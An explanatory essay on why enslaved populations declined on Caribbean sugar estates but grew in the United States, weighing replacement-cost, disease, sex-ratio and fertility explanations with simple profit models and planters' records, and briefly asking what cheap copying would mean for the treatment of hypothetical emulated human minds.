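# Replacement cost and worker mortality on Caribbean and US slave plantations, and what they suggest about copied human minds

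## Two slave populations and the question they raise

Slave traders shipped about 12.5 million captives from Africa between 1501 and 1866, according to SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, an online database that historians built from records of individual voyages. Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, estimated that 10.7 million survived to land in the Americas. Eltis and Richardson (2024), in *Introductory Maps to the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, estimated that 80 percent of them went to places that grew sugar. Less than 4 percent landed in mainland North America.

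By the nineteenth century the United States held more enslaved people than any other country in the Americas. Births there exceeded deaths, and the slave trade contributed little to the population's growth. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths exceeded births for most of the history of slavery, and planters kept up their workforces by buying new captives.

### How many landed and how many were left

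Historians who work from Philip Curtin's 1969 count of the Atlantic slave trade often compare Jamaica with North America. Jamaica imported about 750,000 Africans, and when slavery ended there in 1838, it had just over 300,000 black inhabitants. North America imported about 427,000, and in 1865 the black population of the United States was more than ten times that number.

More recent estimates put the first import figure higher and the second a little lower. Statista's *Estimated number of slaves who arrived from Africa in various regions* (2020), which tabulates SlaveVoyages data, estimates that about 2.3 million people landed in the British Caribbean, almost half of them in Jamaica. Separate Statista tables give 1.02 million for Jamaica and almost 400,000 for mainland North America.

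| | Landed, from Curtin's count | Landed, SlaveVoyages data | Population afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | about 750,000 | about 1.02 million | just over 300,000 (1838) |
| British Caribbean | 1,665,000 | about 2.3 million | 591,000 enslaved (1800) |
| Mainland North America | about 427,000 | almost 400,000 | more than 4 million (1865) |

Richard Dunn's *A Tale of Two Plantations* quotes Curtin's total of 4,683,000 for the Caribbean islands. Osho News' *The Atlantic Slave Trade* (2017), reprinted from *Slate*, gives 4 million for the British, French, Dutch and Danish colonies, which leaves out Spanish Cuba. Dunn also quotes 399,000 for North America from Curtin, so even Curtin's older count is cited in more than one version.

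Much of the gap between 750,000 and 1.02 million for Jamaica probably consists of people whom merchants re-exported. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, added up officials' tax records of the trade. He found that merchants imported 828,185 people and re-exported 193,597, leaving 634,588, or 76.6 percent. If that share held for the whole 1.02 million, about 780,000 stayed, which is close to the older figure. Many of the rest went to Spanish colonies. SlaveVoyages' *The Intra-American Slave Trade Database* (2018) describes ships of the South Sea Company, the British firm with the contract to supply captives to Spanish America, that put some captives ashore in Kingston, took others on board and sailed on.

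Onward traffic of this kind still makes the totals uncertain. Eltis argues in *Atlantic Cataclysm* that two-thirds of all captives ended up in the Spanish and Portuguese Americas. If more people moved on from British ports, fewer died in British colonies. But no plausible correction closes the gap with North America. By Sheridan's figures, Jamaican planters needed some 575,000 new workers to increase the island's enslaved population by about 250,000 during the eighteenth century.

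### Births, deaths and purchases

Totals like these depend on how long ago people arrived as well as how they fared, so demographers prefer yearly rates. The birth and death rates are the numbers of births and deaths in a year per thousand people. The difference between them is called natural increase when births exceed deaths and natural decrease when deaths exceed births. Both leave out anyone whom traders bring in or take away.

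Suppose a colony has 1,000 enslaved people, with a birth rate of 20 per thousand and a death rate of 50. Its natural decrease is 30 per thousand, or 3 percent a year. If the planters buy nobody, about 740 people remain after ten years. If they buy 30 people in the first year and 30 in every year after, the number stays at 1,000. If they buy 50 a year, the population reaches about 1,175 after ten years, and anyone who looked only at headcounts would see steady growth. The planters would have bought 500 people to gain 175. (This is generous to the planters, since it assumes that newcomers die no faster than everyone else.)

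In the decades before the American Civil War, the enslaved population of the United States grew by natural increase at about 25 percent a decade. Caribbean and Brazilian slave populations commonly had a natural decrease of 20 percent a decade. The American population grew because very high birth rates exceeded very high death rates, so its growth is not evidence of kind treatment. Richard Steckel, an economic historian, found that 46 percent of enslaved children in the South died before age fifteen, compared with 28 percent of white children.

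The loss of slaves in Jamaica is more certain than whether the rate of loss rose or fell. Sheridan's calculation, which he calls crude, has the annual decrease falling from 3.5 percent in the second quarter of the eighteenth century to 2.7 percent in the third and 2.0 percent in the fourth. Burnard (2023), in *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean*, has it rising from 2.5 percent in 1726–1750 to 3.4 percent in 1751–1775. For Barbados he gives a rise from 2.8 to 4.8 percent. These rates depend on import totals and rough population counts, and a modest error in either can change the result. The disagreement matters here because, as Burnard notes, slave prices rose steeply in the second half of the century. If owners took more care of workers as they became more expensive, we would expect the rate of loss to fall, as it does in Sheridan's figures. Burnard thinks planters responded to higher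 labour costs by driving people harder, and that sugar output per worker doubled between 1750 and 1810.

Better records begin only in 1817, when Jamaica started to register its enslaved people every three years. The Gleaner (2026) describes a project, Valuable Lives, that will put the 1817–1832 registers online over the next three years. These registers include over 300,000 people but cover only the period after imports from Africa had stopped.

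Contemporaries called the first one to three years after arrival from Africa "seasoning", and people born in the Americas "Creoles". Death rates were highest during seasoning, and Curtin thought that perhaps a third of newcomers died in the first year or so. By Burnard's count, births made up only 16.4 percent of additions to the enslaved population of the British Caribbean in the first decade of the eighteenth century, and 31.4 percent in the 1790s. Slave ships brought the rest. African-born people were still a majority of the enslaved there in 1800, while Creoles were a majority of the enslaved in North America by 1740.

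### The work

Cane on a Caribbean estate took well over a year to ripen, so gangs prepared some fields while cane grew in others. In the autumn the strongest men and women used hoes to dig rows of square holes for the cane cuttings. They carried dung to the holes, often in baskets on their heads, then planted and weeded. Harvest ran from about January to June. Cut cane spoils within a day or two, so the gangs had to cut and cart it at the pace of the mill. The mill and boiling house ran through the night, with workers in shifts. An estate was both a farm and a factory, with dozens or hundreds of enslaved workers. Burnard judges that they worked harder than any other group in the eighteenth century, and that women came to do a growing share of the heaviest field labour. In Jamaica, enslaved workers also had to grow much of their own food in whatever time the estate left them.

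Tobacco workers in Virginia and Maryland sowed seedbeds in late winter, moved the seedlings to the fields in spring, and spent the summer hoeing, picking off worms and pinching out unwanted shoots. They cut the plants around the end of summer, cured the leaf in barns and packed it over the winter. On cotton plantations, gangs planted in spring, thinned and hoed until midsummer, and picked from late August until Christmas or later. Overseers weighed what each person picked and often whipped those who fell short. Picked cotton keeps, so it could wait for the gin (the machine that separates fibre from seed), and nobody had to feed a mill at night. Women and older children could pick alongside the men, and cotton planters bought men and women in roughly equal numbers. Plantations were usually much smaller than sugar estates.

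### The end of imports and the end of slavery

Parliament banned the slave trade to British colonies in 1807. Congress passed a similar ban the same month, which took effect on 1 January 1808. Neither law freed anyone already enslaved. American owners kept buying people from one another in a large internal trade that moved workers from the older states to the south and west. The Emancipation Act came into force in the British colonies in 1834 but bound most former slaves to their old masters as "apprentices" until 1838. Slavery in the United States ended in 1865. Jamaica therefore had about thirty years of slavery and apprenticeship without a legal supply of captives from Africa, and the United States had fifty-seven years of slavery without one.

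### Replacement cost and its rivals

One common explanation of the contrast starts from replacement cost, meaning what an owner must pay, in money and lost output, to replace a worker who dies or wears out with an equally useful one. When replacement is cheap, an owner profits by working people harder and spending less on them, even though more of them die, but when it is expensive, the owner profits by keeping workers alive and raising their children.

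Sheridan gives this explanation some support, writing that it generally cost a Jamaican planter more to raise a Creole child than to buy an African. Other historians emphasize different causes. Sugar work may have been deadly regardless of what enslaved people cost, and the obvious place to test this is Louisiana's sugar district, where deaths exceeded births even though it was in the United States. Curtin stressed disease, because captives arrived with no resistance to local infections. The sex ratio also mattered, since a population with few women has few births, and Sheridan's sample of 121 cargoes to Jamaica had about nine males for every five females. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that death rates in the Caribbean were only slightly higher than in the United States and that the main difference was in fertility. They suggested that African mothers breastfed for two years or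 more and so had children further apart.

These explanations are hard to separate because cheap captives contribute to several of them. A planter who can buy a grown man this year has less reason to wait fifteen years for a child to grow up. If he buys mostly men, he unbalances the sexes, and every purchase exposes another person to unfamiliar diseases. A low price could therefore raise deaths and reduce births even where no owner decided to work anyone to death. But African arrivals in North America were also about two-thirds male and also fell sick in large numbers, yet natural increase began there a century before the import ban.

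### Workers who could be copied

Here, an emulation is a person's brain copied in enough detail to run as software and behave as that person would. None exists. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 when neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. An emulation would also need details that a wiring diagram leaves out, about how each cell responds and how the connections change as the animal learns. This report's question about emulations is therefore conditional: if someone built one, how would its owner have reason to treat it?

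The Caribbean comparison is relevant because of what it cost planters to replace a worker. Once an emulation exists as a file, making another copy would cost almost nothing, although each copy would still need hardware and energy to run. A planter in Kingston had to buy a captive from a merchant, then feed and house someone who had to learn the work and might die during seasoning before doing much of it. A copy would start with all the skills of the original. If low replacement cost made sugar planters careless with workers' lives, the owner of an emulation would have even less reason for care. But this inference assumes that low replacement cost caused the high mortality, rather than the work of growing cane or the fevers. It also assumes that harsh treatment would save the owner something even when the worker is software, which needs no food and can't catch malaria.

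## An owner's choice between sparing and replacing a worker

The idea that cheap replacement makes owners careless comes from a fairly simple profit calculation. Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, assumes an owner who wants as much wealth as possible and decides both how hard a slave works and what the slave eats. Free workers make both decisions themselves, and will give up some income for rest or a more bearable pace. The owner values a slave's rest only if it keeps the slave fit for work. Real planters also cared about status and feared revolt, so this is a simplification, but it isolates the effect of the profit motive.

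### One place in a field gang

Suppose a planter keeps one place in his gang filled by buying a new worker as soon as the old one dies. Sugar estates came close to this. Khan (2022), in *The Labor Productivity Differential Between the West Indies and West Africa*, cites a rule of thumb of one slave per acre, which planters followed even as sugar yields per acre rose.

Let P be the replacement cost, r the interest rate, and d the annual death risk, meaning the chance that the worker dies within a year. Then:

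Yearly profit = output − upkeep − rP − dP

Upkeep is what the owner spends on food, clothing, shelter, medicine and rest. The term rP is the interest he could have earned by lending the money he has tied up in the worker. The term dP is the average yearly cost, per worker, of replacing those who die. With 100 workers and a 5 percent yearly risk of death, he buys about five replacements a year, which costs a twentieth of P per worker. The worker's suffering affects this calculation only if it lowers output or causes a death.

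The planter controls the pace of work and the level of upkeep, and there is a rule for each. A faster pace brings more output but also more deaths. He gains by driving people harder as long as the extra output is worth more than the extra death risk multiplied by P, and he stops where the two are equal. (In calculus terms, the derivative of output with respect to pace equals P times the derivative of the death risk.)

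The owner spends on upkeep until the last pound saves one pound in expected replacement cost. Suppose that one more pound a year for food and medicine would cut a worker's risk of death from 5 to 3 percent. That saves 0.02P in expected replacement cost, so he spends the pound only if P is above 50 pounds. If a second pound would cut the risk from 3 to 2 percent, he spends it only if P is above 100 pounds. Food also gives people the strength to work, and Barzel compares an owner who starves his slaves to a truck owner who withholds petrol. The full calculation therefore adds the value of any extra output to the replacement cost saved.

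### The break-even price

The numbers in this example are invented. At a normal pace, a worker yields 10 pounds a year after upkeep and has a 3 percent risk of dying that year. At a hard pace, the worker yields 12 pounds and the risk is 7 percent. The hard pace brings in 2 pounds more but adds 4 percentage points to the risk, so the break-even price of a replacement, at which the gain equals the expected loss, is 2/0.04 = 50 pounds.

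| Replacement cost (pounds) | Yearly profit, normal pace | Yearly profit, hard pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 12.00 |
| 30 | 9.10 | 9.90 |
| 50 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| 72 | 7.84 | 6.96 |

The table leaves out interest because it is the same at both paces. If the death risk stayed constant with age, a worker would live another 33 years on average at the normal pace and 14 at the hard pace. So an owner who can replace people for 30 pounds would take about 19 years off someone's life for an extra 0.8 pounds a year. A real planter could choose from many paces, so his behaviour would change gradually with the price instead of suddenly at 50 pounds.

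Replacing a worker could cost much more than the dockside price of a captive, because so many newcomers died during seasoning. Curtin estimated that about a third died, and Khan cites J. R. Ward's finding that 40 to 50 percent died within three years in the West Indies between 1700 and 1750. If a third of newcomers die before they are useful, a planter who pays 30 pounds a head spends 45 pounds per surviving worker. If half die, he spends 60, which is above the break-even price in the example. These figures overstate the loss a little, since many people did some work before they died. Sparing a seasoned worker could therefore save a planter money even when new captives were cheap, so a low market price is weaker evidence for the replacement-cost argument than it first appears.

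### When replacement is almost free

As P falls towards zero, a death costs the owner less and less. By the first rule, he raises the pace until driving workers harder adds no output. That limit exists because tired people work badly. Barzel notes that even an owner who could force any number of hours would stop short of twenty-four a day, since fatigue eventually means that an extra hour adds nothing. By the second rule, the owner spends on upkeep only what he gets back as output. He feeds people who are working, but he has no financial reason to nurse someone unlikely to recover soon. A worker who costs nothing to replace still gets some food and rest, so the prediction is a short life rather than immediate starvation.

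Anderson and Tollison (1985), in *Life in the Gulag*, apply this reasoning to Soviet labour camps under Stalin. Camp managers had output quotas and could replace prisoners "at essentially zero cost", since the police could arrest more people. Managers still had reason to provide limited shelter, food and rest, because they needed prisoners who could work to meet the quota, and new arrivals might need training. Medical care was generally not worth the expense to them.

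The camps are an imperfect example of low replacement cost. The managers didn't own the prisoners and couldn't sell them, so a manager would have lost little from a death even if prisoners had been scarce for the state as a whole. The camps also existed partly to punish. Anderson and Tollison suggest that where Caribbean owners worked slaves to death, it was usually because transaction costs kept the slave market from working well. But under the formula, a replacement cost of 30 pounds makes the hard pace more profitable even if the market works perfectly.

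### When the interest rate matters

In the example so far, high interest rates do not make the planter more reckless, even though they make future work worth less today. He has P tied up in a worker whichever pace he chooses, so the interest on it, rP, is the same in both cases. This holds as long as he can always buy a replacement at P and overwork kills at once.

If overwork kills a worker only years later, the planter's choice also depends on the interest rate. Suppose a replacement costs 72 pounds, and a year of hard driving adds 4 percentage points to the chance that the worker dies ten years later. The expected loss is 2.88 pounds, ten years from now. At 3 percent interest, that loss is worth 2.14 pounds today, which is more than the 2 pounds of extra output, so the planter spares the worker. At 6 percent, it is worth only 1.61 pounds, so he drives the worker hard. The loss would be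 smaller still if the worker might die of something else first, or if the planter might sell the worker before the damage shows.

Feeding children involves the same kind of delay. Rees, Komlos and colleagues (2003), in *Optimal food allocation in a slave economy*, model an owner who spreads food over a slave's whole life to maximise his own wealth. Food in childhood and adolescence determines how much the slave can do as an adult. An owner who rears children therefore pays for food years before he sees the benefit, while one who buys only adults never faces that decision. (The next section covers the cost of raising a child.)

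Interest also matters if the owner can't replace the worker at all. What he loses by a death is then the value of the work that the person would have done:

Value of future work = (output − upkeep)/(r + d)

With 5 percent interest, a worker in the example is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.03) = 125 pounds at the normal pace and 12/(0.05 + 0.07) = 100 pounds at the hard pace, so the owner does better to spare the worker. At 17 percent interest, both values are 50 pounds. Above that rate, hard driving is more profitable because the worker's future work is worth less than the break-even price.

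An owner in a country closed to slave imports is usually between these cases. He can still buy from a neighbour, but the neighbour will want roughly what the worker's future labour is worth. At 5 percent interest, that is 125 pounds in the example, enough to make sparing the worker the profitable choice.

### Why dear workers might still be driven hard

A rise in slave prices protects workers if captives have become scarcer, but it may not protect them at all if the crop has become more profitable. The replacement-cost argument often omits this distinction and claims only that owners take better care of slaves where slaves cost more. Suppose that sugar doubles in value. The extra output from hard driving is then worth 4 pounds instead of 2, and the break-even price rises to 100 pounds. A worker who costs 72 pounds to replace was worth sparing before, but now hard driving brings in 4 pounds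 and costs the owner only 2.88 pounds in extra deaths.

Ergin and Sayan (1997), in *A Microeconomic Analysis of Slavery in Comparison to Free Labor Economies*, provide another reason for doubt. In their model, the owner needs a certain amount of labour and chooses how many slaves will supply it. They point out that imports make this choice possible even in the short run. Holding a slave costs him interest and depreciation each year, less any expected rise in the slave's price. Upkeep per slave rises faster than hours worked, which limits how much he can save by having fewer people work longer. When slaves become more expensive to hold, he keeps fewer of them and each one works longer. If upkeep rises with the square of hours, quadrupling the yearly holding cost doubles each slave's hours. A factory owner has a similar reason to run an expensive machine on double shifts.

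In that model, slaves wear out at a constant rate however long they work, so the owner need not consider deaths from overwork. If deaths do rise with hours, two effects oppose each other, and the outcome depends on how steeply deaths rise. Either complication could help explain why Burnard finds planters driving people harder in the second half of the eighteenth century, when slave prices were rising sharply. We can't treat his finding as refuting the replacement-cost argument without knowing how much of the price rise came from the value of sugar.

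### What the published models assume

Many of the best-known formal economic models of slavery are about the American South and concern how owners got people to work. In *The Optimal Utilization of Slaves* (Canarella and Tomaske, 1975), an owner chooses a mixture of force and rewards, or "bribes". The labour he gets depends on that mixture, multiplied by a fixed number of slaves, so overwork never kills anyone in the model. Canarella and Tomaske justify this by saying there is no evidence that Southern planters systematically starved slaves or worked them to death. They add that an analysis should include that possibility where slave prices were low because captives were a by-product of war or political oppression, a condition that describes much of the Atlantic slave trade. The model is therefore no evidence that Southern owners spared their slaves, since it assumes they did.

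Ronald Findlay's 1975 model concerns incentives and manumission (the freeing of slaves), and Ergin and Sayan class it with work on punishment, rewards and the cost of supervision. In later work along these lines, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, find that coercion always increases effort, and that employers use more of it on workers with worse alternatives. Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and Information*, argues that masters offered rewards, including freedom, where they couldn't easily tell how well a slave was working. He finds that slaves in such occupations had better chances of manumission in both Rome and the Atlantic world. Digging cane holes, by contrast, was very easy to monitor because an overseer could count the holes.

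Bergstrom (1971), in *On the Existence and Optimality of Competitive Equilibrium for a Slave Economy*, is closer to the question of replacement. The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer had calculated that slave prices just before the Civil War roughly equalled the present value of slaves' future labour. They took this as a sign that slavery would not have died out for economic reasons. Bergstrom replied that it showed only that the capital market for slaves was working well. Whether slavery could last, he argued, depended on whether a newborn slave was worth anything to an owner and whether a freed adult could earn enough to repay the purchase price. He concluded that a newborn did have positive value, and that spotty evidence suggested many freed adults could have repaid the price. The newborn's value matters more here, because if it is negative, an owner has a reason to discourage births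 and will depend on purchases to replace the dead.

Barzel comes nearest to testing the upkeep rule. If a slave will die without help, an owner who cares only about money will pay up to the slave's market value to prevent the death. A woman of childbearing age was worth about 400 to 500 dollars on the market, and an infant about 50 dollars. Fogel and Engerman had found that slave women died in childbirth less often than white Southern women, while slave babies died more often than white babies. They called this a strange paradox, and Barzel argues that the difference in price explains it. His explanation is clever, but he admits that he selected some of his evidence because it fitted his theory.

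He also gives a reason why owners might work even expensive slaves to death. If an overseer sets each person's daily quota by that person's strength, everyone has a reason to pretend to be weak. Setting the same quota for all removes that reason, but the weakest may collapse trying to meet it. An owner could accept an occasional death to keep the others at work. In slave caravans in Africa, traders commonly killed people who fell behind, to deter others from feigning exhaustion. Individual deaths from overwork therefore don't prove that replacements were cheap.

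### What a year of slave labour cost

To use the formula on real plantations, we need the yearly cost of a slave, which hire rates show more directly than purchase prices do. In *Were slaves cheap laborers?*, Rönnbäck (2021) compared four collections of hire records from the American South with the wages of free labourers. An owner who hired out a slave for a year presumably set a price that covered interest and the risk of death, so Rönnbäck did not have to estimate either. He concludes that free labour cost roughly twice as much as slave labour.

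Between 1830 and 1860 the purchase price of a slave rose from about 600 to about 1,600 dollars, and hire rates rose similarly. In the later decades a typical yearly rate was between 100 and 200 dollars, and the hirer also paid for food, housing and medical bills. A rate of 150 dollars on a price of 1,600 is a little over 9 percent. This corresponds to r + d in the formula, less whatever the owner expected to gain from rising prices. We can't tell from the rate alone how much of the 9 percent was for the risk of death.

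Khan collected daily hire rates from West Indian sugar colonies and multiplied them by 365. Nobody hired slaves for every day of the year, so his yearly figures are upper limits.

| Years | Upkeep (pounds a year) | Hire, Barbados | Hire, Jamaica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1670–1725 | 2 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| 1761–1763 | 4 | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| 1783–1791 | 4 | 11.4 | 24.3 |
| 1792–1798 | 4 | 13.7 | 33.5 |
| 1799–1819 | 4.5 | 18.3 | 36.5 |

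Assuming 270 working days a year instead of 365, the last Jamaican figure would be about 27 pounds. The upkeep figures are also rough, since Khan gives 3.2 pounds for 1820–1834 in one place and 5.5 in another. He attributes the jump in Jamaican rates from the 1780s partly to speculation, because planters expected the slave trade to end.

Even with these reservations, upkeep was small compared with the value of the work. A Jamaican planter in the early 1760s who cut a worker's upkeep by a quarter would have saved about one pound a year. If hunger then reduced the worker's output by a tenth, he would have lost roughly what he saved. He could gain far more from longer hours and a faster pace. If low replacement cost did shorten lives on sugar estates, overwork is a more likely cause than savings on rations, though people who had to grow their own food after a long day in the field would have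 suffered from both.

### What only records can settle

The formula shows that cheap replacement can be enough to make deadly work profitable, even for an owner with no wish to harm anyone. It can't show that this happened in Jamaica. That would require knowing how much extra sugar hard driving produced and how many extra deaths it caused. If it caused few, driving even expensive slaves hard would have been profitable.

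A high death rate also doesn't show which pace the owner chose. If a fever adds 5 percentage points to the death risk at both paces in the example, the risk becomes 8 percent at the normal pace and 12 percent at the hard one. The difference is still 4 points, so the break-even price is still 50 pounds. An owner who faces a replacement cost of 72 pounds would spare his workers and still lose 8 percent of them a year. The fever does change the decision of an owner who can't replace the dead, because it has the same effect as 5 more points of interest. Hard driving then pays once interest passes 12 percent instead of 17. In that case disease makes the owner less careful, although disease and replacement cost are usually presented as competing explanations.

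The calculation also assumes that the planter knows the risks. In a gang of 100 he would lose on average about three people a year at the normal pace and seven at the hard pace. But in about one year in eight, a gang at the hard pace would by chance have no more deaths than a similar gang at the normal pace. A planter with several decades of accounts could probably have seen the difference, but a new manager with two or three bad years behind him could easily have blamed the weather or a sickly shipload of captives. Finding out whether planters did think about deaths in this way would require evidence from their letters and account books.

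## What planters wrote and calculated about buying workers and raising children

In 1751 a planter in Antigua told a visiting slave-ship captain that people there had calculated, as exactly as they could, which way of managing slaves saved the most money. Owners could give slaves moderate work and plenty of food so that they lived to old age, or they could work them as hard as possible on poor food, wear them out before they became useless, and buy others. The planter said that wearing them out had proved much cheaper, and that he could name several estates where slaves seldom lived more than nine years.

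The captain published this from memory more than thirty years later, when he had turned against the slave trade and Parliament was about to investigate it. He recorded no figures. On an estate where no worker survived more than nine years, the owner would have had to replace at least a ninth of his workers every year. That is far above any loss rate Burnard gives for Barbados, so such estates were probably unusual.

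Historians have better evidence that planters compared the cost of buying workers with the cost of raising them. Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, writes that planters made this comparison and that, before 1807, they regarded buying as necessary. Sheridan (1985), in *Doctors and Slaves*, judges that the low cost of imported slaves was probably the main reason deaths exceeded births. Planters had earlier relied less on purchases. Richard Ligon, who lived in Barbados from 1647 to 1650, wrote that planters there bought as many women as men and encouraged them to have families. As sugar became the islands' main crop, planters came to prefer young men, who lost no working time to pregnancy and child care.

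### The cost of raising a worker

A planter who bought a captive got an adult whose upbringing other people had paid for. Curtin claimed that even in Africa it cost more to raise a child to fourteen than to buy a grown captive. Khan doubts this because Curtin compared prices that included the cost of loading the food and captives onto ships.

A planter who raised a child paid for years of keep, lost some of the mother's labour, and got nothing back if the child died. So:

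Cost of one reared worker = (mothers' lost work + children's keep, both with interest) ÷ number of children who survive to working age

The cost of raising children has to include the upkeep of those who die, but only for as long as they live. Multiplying fourteen years of food by the number of births would overstate the cost, because it would count fourteen years of food even for a baby who died in its first week.

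John Castles, a doctor who practised in Grenada for more than twenty years, told a parliamentary inquiry that about a third of babies on the estates he attended died within a month. He thought fewer than a third reached puberty. We can assume, then, that of every three babies, one died in the first month, one died at four, and one started work at fourteen. We can also assume that a child's keep cost half of Khan's figure of 4 pounds a year for an adult in the early 1760s.

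We can estimate the value of the mother's lost work from the claims of James Tobin, a former planter in St Kitts and Nevis who defended the planters in print. He said that women had a month off after giving birth, and that while they were suckling they started an hour or more after the others and left an hour earlier. Robert Thomas, a doctor in Nevis, said that few women weaned a child before the age of two. At the Jamaican hire rate of the early 1760s, about 9 pounds for a 270-day year, the month off and the shorter days come to a little under 4 pounds. Lighter work late in pregnancy might bring the total to 5 pounds, or about 2 pounds if the baby dies in the first month.

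The table also shows the result if half of all babies survive, which is close to what Steckel found in the American South. That case assumes the other half die in the first month. The last column gives the price of a captive at which buying and raising cost the same. As in the earlier example, a third of captives die before they are useful, so this price is two-thirds of the cost of a reared worker.

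| Babies who reach fourteen | Interest rate | Cost of one reared worker (pounds) | Price of a captive at which the costs are equal (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 0% | 48 | 32 |
| One in three | 6% | 85 | 57 |
| One in three | 10% | 126 | 84 |
| One in two | 0% | 35 | 23 |
| One in two | 6% | 58 | 39 |
| One in two | 10% | 83 | 55 |

Buying is cheaper in every row but one when a captive costs 30 pounds, while raising is cheaper in every row but one when the price is 60. Which is cheaper also depends on interest and child survival, so two planters on the same island could reasonably have disagreed. The table leaves out children's work. If their work covered their upkeep from the age of eight, the 57 pounds in the second row would fall to about 47.

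Rising slave prices did not necessarily make births more profitable. By 1799–1819 the Jamaican hire rate had tripled, so a mother's lost time cost three times as much. With that rate and slightly higher upkeep, the 57 pounds becomes about 98. In 1805, valuers put the 2,990 people on John Tharp's Jamaican properties at an average of 98 pounds in the island's currency, or about 70 pounds sterling. That average covered all ages, so a strong young adult would have cost more. Even so, it isn't obvious that a planter who did the sum in 1805 would have decided to raise children.

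### Did owners discourage births?

The sociologist Orlando Patterson argued that Jamaican owners, besides preferring to buy workers, saw child-rearing as a distraction from women's work and often punished women who became pregnant. He also thought slavery had left the slaves too demoralised to want families.

James Ramsay, an Anglican clergyman in St Kitts, wrote in 1784 that managers often kept pregnant enslaved women at field work into the last month, and that many miscarried. He said some managers were openly pleased by the miscarriages, because a woman without a child "will have no pretence for indulgence". Henry Coor, a millwright who had worked in Jamaica for fifteen years, testified about estates whose owners lived in Britain. He said he had often heard overseers there say they would far rather enslaved children died than lived.

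Those owners were absentees, and their overseers' interests differed from their own. A pregnancy reduced the labour an overseer had for the current crop, while the grown child would benefit the owner fourteen years later, when the overseer had probably moved on. The Jamaican assembly tried to correct this with an act of 1788, which required an owner to pay the overseer twenty shillings for each slave born on the estate and repaid the owner through a tax remission. In 1792 the assembly raised the payment to three pounds but limited it to births that increased the estate's slave population.

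The price of infants is the main evidence against Patterson's view. In the British West Indies, a one-year-old was worth about 5 to 10 percent as much as an adult man, similar to the United States. If owners had considered children a burden, we might expect a baby to have been worth nothing.

The price of a one-year-old means that an owner lost money if the child died, but not that he had wanted the pregnancy, because by then he had already borne part of the cost. Suppose that an adult man cost 50 pounds in the early 1760s and a one-year-old was therefore worth between 2.50 and 5 pounds. If a third of babies died in the first month, each birth would be worth an average of 1.70 to 3.30 pounds to the owner. By the assumptions above, it would also cost him about 2.80 pounds of the mother's work in the first year. He might make a small profit or a loss on births, even though infants had a positive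 price.

The percentage was similar in the United States, but it would pay for about twice as much labour there. In Jamaica, where hire was 9 pounds a year, 5 to 10 percent of the price of a 50-pound man would pay for between three and seven months of field labour. In the United States, using the earlier figures of 150 dollars for a year's hire and 1,600 for an adult, the same share would pay for between six and thirteen months. The same amount of a mother's lost time therefore used up about twice as much of the child's value in Jamaica.

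These calculations suggest that many Jamaican owners had little financial reason to encourage or prevent births. They might have welcomed children who arrived without much trouble but refused to give up sugar production to have more of them. Sheridan similarly concludes that planters valued women more as "work units" than as "breeding units". Patterson's evidence that slaves had lost interest in children is weaker, because much of it comes from slaveowners who wanted to blame the slaves for the falling population.

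### Manuals, rewards and who looked after the children

Some owners tried to increase births before abolition became a political question. When Richard Beckford left Jamaica for England in 1754, he told the agents running his estates to provide warm houses for women in childbirth and light work while they were breastfeeding. Philip Gibbes, an absentee with an estate in Barbados, gave mothers half a day off a month for each child, up to four children. He wanted pregnant women to have their own rooms in the estate hospital and children to have a nursery and playground, and he suggested giving the children small farm tools as toys. He said his printed instructions came from letters he had written before the American Revolution, and denied that he had published them to defend planters against their critics.

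*Home-grown Slaves* (Turner, 2011) dates the start of a wider effort in Jamaica to 1788, when abolitionists had begun to threaten the supply of captives. Collins, a doctor and planter who had spent fourteen years in St Vincent, gave the fullest medical advice in *Practical rules for the management and medical treatment of negro slaves* (1803). He urged owners to provide proper food, clothing and housing and to give up the most extreme punishments. He wrote as a slaveowner who wanted to get more work from an estate by losing fewer workers to disease. His advice follows the upkeep rule from the previous section.

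Not all owners followed such advice. Collins said nursing was so important that the best woman in the gang was not too good for it. Two years later, Tharp's estates had 51 medical attendants, and valuers described 44 of them as old, weak or ill. Of the seven midwives, five were weak and one was insane. The ten women who nursed or looked after children were valued at an average of about 34 pounds in Jamaican currency, roughly a third of the average for all Tharp's slaves. Tharp was one of the richest planters on the island and had built a large hospital, but he apparently considered healthy women too valuable in the field to spare.

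Other owners paid mothers small sums. In January 1805 Rowland Fearon, the newly appointed agent for Lord Penrhyn's Jamaican estates, reported that he moved women to light work as soon as he saw they were pregnant. For each baby alive at one month, he gave the midwife 6 shillings and 8 pence and the mother 3 shillings and 4 pence to buy a fowl. He called these payments "small trifles", and at the Jamaican hire rates Khan collected, the mother's share would have hired a worker for less than two days. The lighter work probably cost Penrhyn far more than the payments. After the slave trade ended, John Baillie, another Jamaican planter, offered two dollars to any mother who weaned her child at twelve months, but none accepted between 1808 and 1832. Baillie thought they preferred the easier work he allowed them while they were breastfeeding.

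### Births in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, abolitionists claimed that planters on the worn-out land of Virginia and Maryland survived by breeding slaves for sale to the cotton states. The economic historian Richard Sutch also argued that owners interfered in slaves' lives to get more births. Fogel and Engerman disagreed, arguing that owners encouraged families and welcomed children but did not manage reproduction the way livestock breeders do.

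An owner could profit from births. Most people sold in the interstate trade were teenagers and young adults, so a Virginia owner who had fed an enslaved child for fifteen years could sell them at an age when demand was high. Over the long run, the price also had to cover the cost of rearing. If raising children had lost money after the import ban, owners would have had reason to raise fewer, and prices would have risen.

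Interstate slave traders never mentioned a specialised breeding farm in thousands of detailed letters to each other. This is the best evidence against such farms, and it is fairly convincing. Traders wrote constantly about where to find the people their customers wanted, and a farm that produced slaves for sale would have been an obvious supplier.

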